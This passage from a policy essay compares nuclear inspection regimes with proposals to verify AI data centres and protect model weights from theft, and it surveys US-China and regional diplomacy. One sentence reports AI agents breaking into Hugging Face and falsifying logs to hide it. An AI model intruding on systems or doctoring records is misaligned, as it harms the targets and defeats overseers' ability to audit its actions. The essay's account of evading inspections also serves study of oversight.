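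All these methods have a margin of error. If power readings and reruns could account for the work of the 20,000 chips to within 2 per cent (an invented figure), the work of 400 chips could still go undetected. Those chips could form 25 groups of 16, each group able to run a stolen model. An error of 2 per cent is also much larger than the typical error of about 0.3 per cent that the IAEA expects in the accounts of a uranium fuel factory. Baker and colleagues set out to verify only the use of thousands of chips over several months, and they warn that a state could probably cheat the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress.

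Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) similarly judge, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, that rules on the computations in data centres cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. More than a year later, governments have hardly begun that effort, so five years still looks like a minimum.

### Why the count misses a stolen model

Now suppose a thief copies the protected model of one of the two states. The host started with one model, received none, sent none away, and ended with one. The balance closes exactly, as it would have without the theft.

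Checking more of a model's weights does not help inspectors detect theft, because a thief can copy the weights without removing or changing them. The number of missing items, d in the sampling formula, is therefore zero. Inspectors could use a digital fingerprint to confirm, correctly, that every one of a trillion weights was unchanged even after a thief had copied them all. Nuclear inspectors can often conclude, within a known error, that no large amount of material is missing, but AI inspectors can at best conclude that a theft would have been difficult and that they found no trace of one.

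They would therefore have to inspect the protections. Some are easy to measure. An inspector can test the speed of a building's outgoing line without seeing the model. On a line that carries one gigabit a second, a thief could send out the 1,000 gigabytes of a trillion-weight model in a little over two hours. If the building's only outgoing line carried one megabyte a second, he would need more than 11 days of uninterrupted transmission, and someone would have a better chance of noticing. The inspector can also check who can read the weights and whether they are encrypted whenever they are outside a chip.

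He would also compare the access records with staff rosters and network traffic. But a capable intruder may edit the records. OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026 falsified logs to hide what they had done, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The host could send the inspectors a digital fingerprint of each day's records, which would expose any later change. The fingerprint would not expose access that was never recorded, so the inspectors would want a second set of records from a device that both countries had examined.

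Despite its volume, the verification research offers limited help here. Baker and colleagues exclude the general cybersecurity of AI companies from their study, noting only that some of their methods could help with it. Whistleblowers, for example, could reveal whether staff follow a security rule that affects their daily work, but not a theft that nobody inside had noticed.

One of the methods, if it worked, could make counting useful again. Developers might encrypt the weights so that only chips on an approved list could decrypt them. A thief would then need one of those chips as well as the file, and an inspector who had accounted for every approved chip would know where anyone could run the model. Baker and colleagues mention this as a possibility, but the chips would need security features that still pose unsolved problems.

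### Keeping secrets during an inspection

At Resende, Brazil let inspectors see the pipes but kept the centrifuges covered. Data centres can separate what inspectors learn from what stays secret more precisely, because software can test a secret file and report only the result, much as the "go" or "no-go" instrument at Aramar did with neutron readings. Baker and colleagues would limit an inspector's result to a yes or no where possible. Even a few thousand characters could reveal part of an algorithm, though they could not hold a large model's weights.

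In outline, Harack and colleagues propose that the host's data centre keep a full secret record of its computations and give the other country only short digital fingerprints of it. Later the host would take the record to a separate data centre, which both countries have inspected and a neutral party runs. The computers there would check that the record matches the fingerprints, run the other country's tests on it, publish the results and then delete the record.

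A fingerprint taken at the first visit would also fix a weakness in the nuclear arrangement by showing whether anyone had since changed the design documents that Brazil keeps at home.

The equipment is harder to trust. The system depends on confidential computing, a feature of recent chips meant to keep data secret even from the machine's owner, but someone with physical access to the hardware may be able to defeat it. Taking turns to examine a machine does not help, because whoever has it last could alter it. Harack and colleagues therefore suggest a building where experts from both sides examine equipment together. The neutral data centre would also hold secrets from both countries, so it would attract thieves.

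Governments would be least willing to open military data centres, whose location may itself be secret. Brazil's submarine raises a similar problem. Harack and colleagues offer a speculative solution: both sides inspect a shipping container full of chips, then the owner moves it to a secret location, where sensors continue to show that nobody has opened it. They acknowledge that the other side might locate the container by setting off a minor earthquake and timing when the sensors detect it.

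The other lesson from Resende is to plan for inspection before building the machines. Inspection features inside AI chips take years to design and spread, though some external devices can be fitted to chips already in use. States that want to inspect each other in 2031 would need to start adapting their data centres now, before they know whether they will sign an agreement.

### Recognition without an IAEA

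Outsiders believe ABACC largely because the IAEA reaches its own conclusions about the same material. AI has no such body, so if two governments vouched for each other's data centres, there would be nobody to check whether they were covering for each other.

The United States and China, the two leading countries in AI, disagree about whether to create an AI inspectorate. On 19 November 2026 President Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China's foreign ministry has repeated that it wants the United Nations to have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI* summarises a brief by the UN's Scientific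 Advisory Board on verifying claims about how developers train and test advanced models. The brief can help define what a future inspectorate should check, but it gives nobody the right to enter a data centre.

Existing national bodies might do part of the job. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty under which a network of government AI safety institutes would oversee audits of developers' models, information security and management. Institutes from third countries could repeat a random sample of a joint agency's checks, much as Marzo wants the IAEA to repeat some of ABACC's measurements. These institutes would be less independent than the IAEA, since each answers to a government with its own interests.

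As the seller of the chips, the United States could also recognise countries that inspect each other by offering them easier export terms. The Nuclear Suppliers Group did something similar when it accepted a regional inspectorate in place of the Additional Protocol. Easier terms would give those countries a practical reason to take part, but they would depend on the judgement of one government, which could change the terms at any time. States that refused the NPT because stronger powers controlled it would be unlikely to see this as an improvement.

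### Private owners and foreign data centres

The Brazilian enrichment plants belonged to the navy and to a state company, so a president could order inspections, even if he had to persuade the admirals. Private companies own most of the leading AI models. A government that promised inspections would need a law to make its companies comply, and they could object that the inspectors came from competitors. ABACC borrows its inspectors from the nuclear industry. This works partly because Argentine and Brazilian plants seldom compete for the same customers. An AI agency would probably have to employ permanent inspectors and forbid them to join a rival company for some years after they left.

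Companies would also control much of the information. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the United States and China would each have to require their AI companies to report serious incidents before the two governments could warn each other about them. The governments would need the same reporting requirement for thefts.

A model may not be in the country whose government made the promise. Suppose a company in one of the two invented states keeps its protected model in a rented data centre in a third country. Neither state can send inspectors there without the third country's permission, and the data centre's owner may be based in a fourth. Uranium also crosses borders, but slowly and with paperwork, whereas a company can copy a model to another continent in an afternoon.

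The two states could require their companies to keep protected models in domestic data centres. That would make inspection easier, but it would be expensive for a country with few data centres, and the models might be less secure than they would be with a large foreign provider. The states could instead allow hosting abroad only if the contract gave inspectors access. A big provider might refuse to change its contracts for a small country, and the host government might refuse to let the inspectors in.

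### Two middle powers

Argentina and Brazil would be good candidates for peer verification of AI, and pairs of countries like them would probably find mutual inspection easiest to accept. They already share a nuclear inspection agency, neither has to fear that the other will use inspection data to plan an attack, and neither is far ahead in AI. They would need a new treaty, because the Bilateral Agreement covers only nuclear activities, but they could reuse much of the agency's design.

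It would also protect the least, because a thief who wants a leading model has little reason to look for one in Argentina or Brazil. Foreigners may also own much of the hardware. In November 2026 the US government began to require licences for advanced AI chips sent to Brazil and four Asian countries, but exempted companies with headquarters in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from using American chips through data centres abroad. It gives American owners an advantage over local ones in Brazil but does not cover Argentina, so the two partners would start with different access to chips.

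Argentina and Brazil could still benefit from inspecting each other. A joint agency that could show who was using the chips in both countries would address the concern behind the American rule, and Brazil could ask for better terms in return. They would also learn, at low risk, which methods work. But the United States might trust its own checks more, as outsiders have tended to trust the IAEA's more than ABACC's.

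### A regional group

The four Asian countries in the American rule are Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, all members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. They now face the same American concern about who uses their data centres, so they would have a common reason to inspect those centres. A regional inspectorate could follow a company's chips from one member to another, which a two-country inspectorate often could not do. It would also be harder for one government to influence if it had permanent staff from several countries, as Euratom does.

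With more members, the group could decide by majority, so a country under suspicion could not block a finding. But governments would be more reluctant to join, since they might be outvoted on their most valuable data centres. Members would also have very different numbers of chips. A country with few would send inspectors to its neighbours and receive hardly any, so it would give up little by promising to accept inspections. Countries with large data centres might want something else from it in exchange.

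A group of hosts would be better at accounting for chips than at protecting weights. The most valuable models in their data centres would probably belong to American or Chinese companies, and Washington and Beijing would be reluctant to let inspectors from several other governments study how those companies guard them. The European Union is further along, since its law already requires the most capable models to be secured. But a common authority supervises companies under that law, so EU members do not need to trust each other's inspectors.

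### The United States and China

An agreement between the United States and China could do by far the most good, because those two countries have most of the leading models. It would also be the hardest to accept, because each country regards the other as its main competitor and would have reason to treat the other's inspectors as spies.

The US and China are only beginning to talk about AI safety. Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), and the US government expected the first talks in November. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would use the channel to warn each other about serious incidents. They also expected to exchange methods of testing models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state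 outlet.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Neither government appears to have announced a formal session of the dialogue since then, and neither has publicly proposed inspections. The dispute over chip exports continues.

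Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former White House official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that the United States and China can agree on, VOA reports. He argues that cooperation is harder because China is near enough to the lead to believe it can catch up. The two countries are about where Argentina and Brazil were in 1983, when one president wrote to the other with news that the recipient could not check. Argentina and Brazil took seven more years to agree to inspect each other, and they had much less to fear from inspection than the United States and China do.

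Protecting weights from criminals would be a sensible subject for the next step. According to Yeni Şafak, Bessent has said that future talks could cover the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to groups outside government control. Such groups might acquire these capabilities through a stolen model. The two governments could agree to report thefts through the incident channel. They could then compare security standards and test identical equipment in a shared laboratory, without letting anyone into a working data centre. None of this would stop either country's intelligence services from trying to steal the other's models.

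Other countries might not welcome even a successful agreement between the United States and China. Equal votes would make it fair between those two governments, but not to anyone else. Brazil could object to two leading powers making rules for everyone, as it did when the American and Soviet chairmen presented the NPT. Peer verification would be easiest to accept for pairs of countries with few models worth stealing. The United States and China have the most to protect, and each would have to admit inspectors from the country most likely to steal its models.
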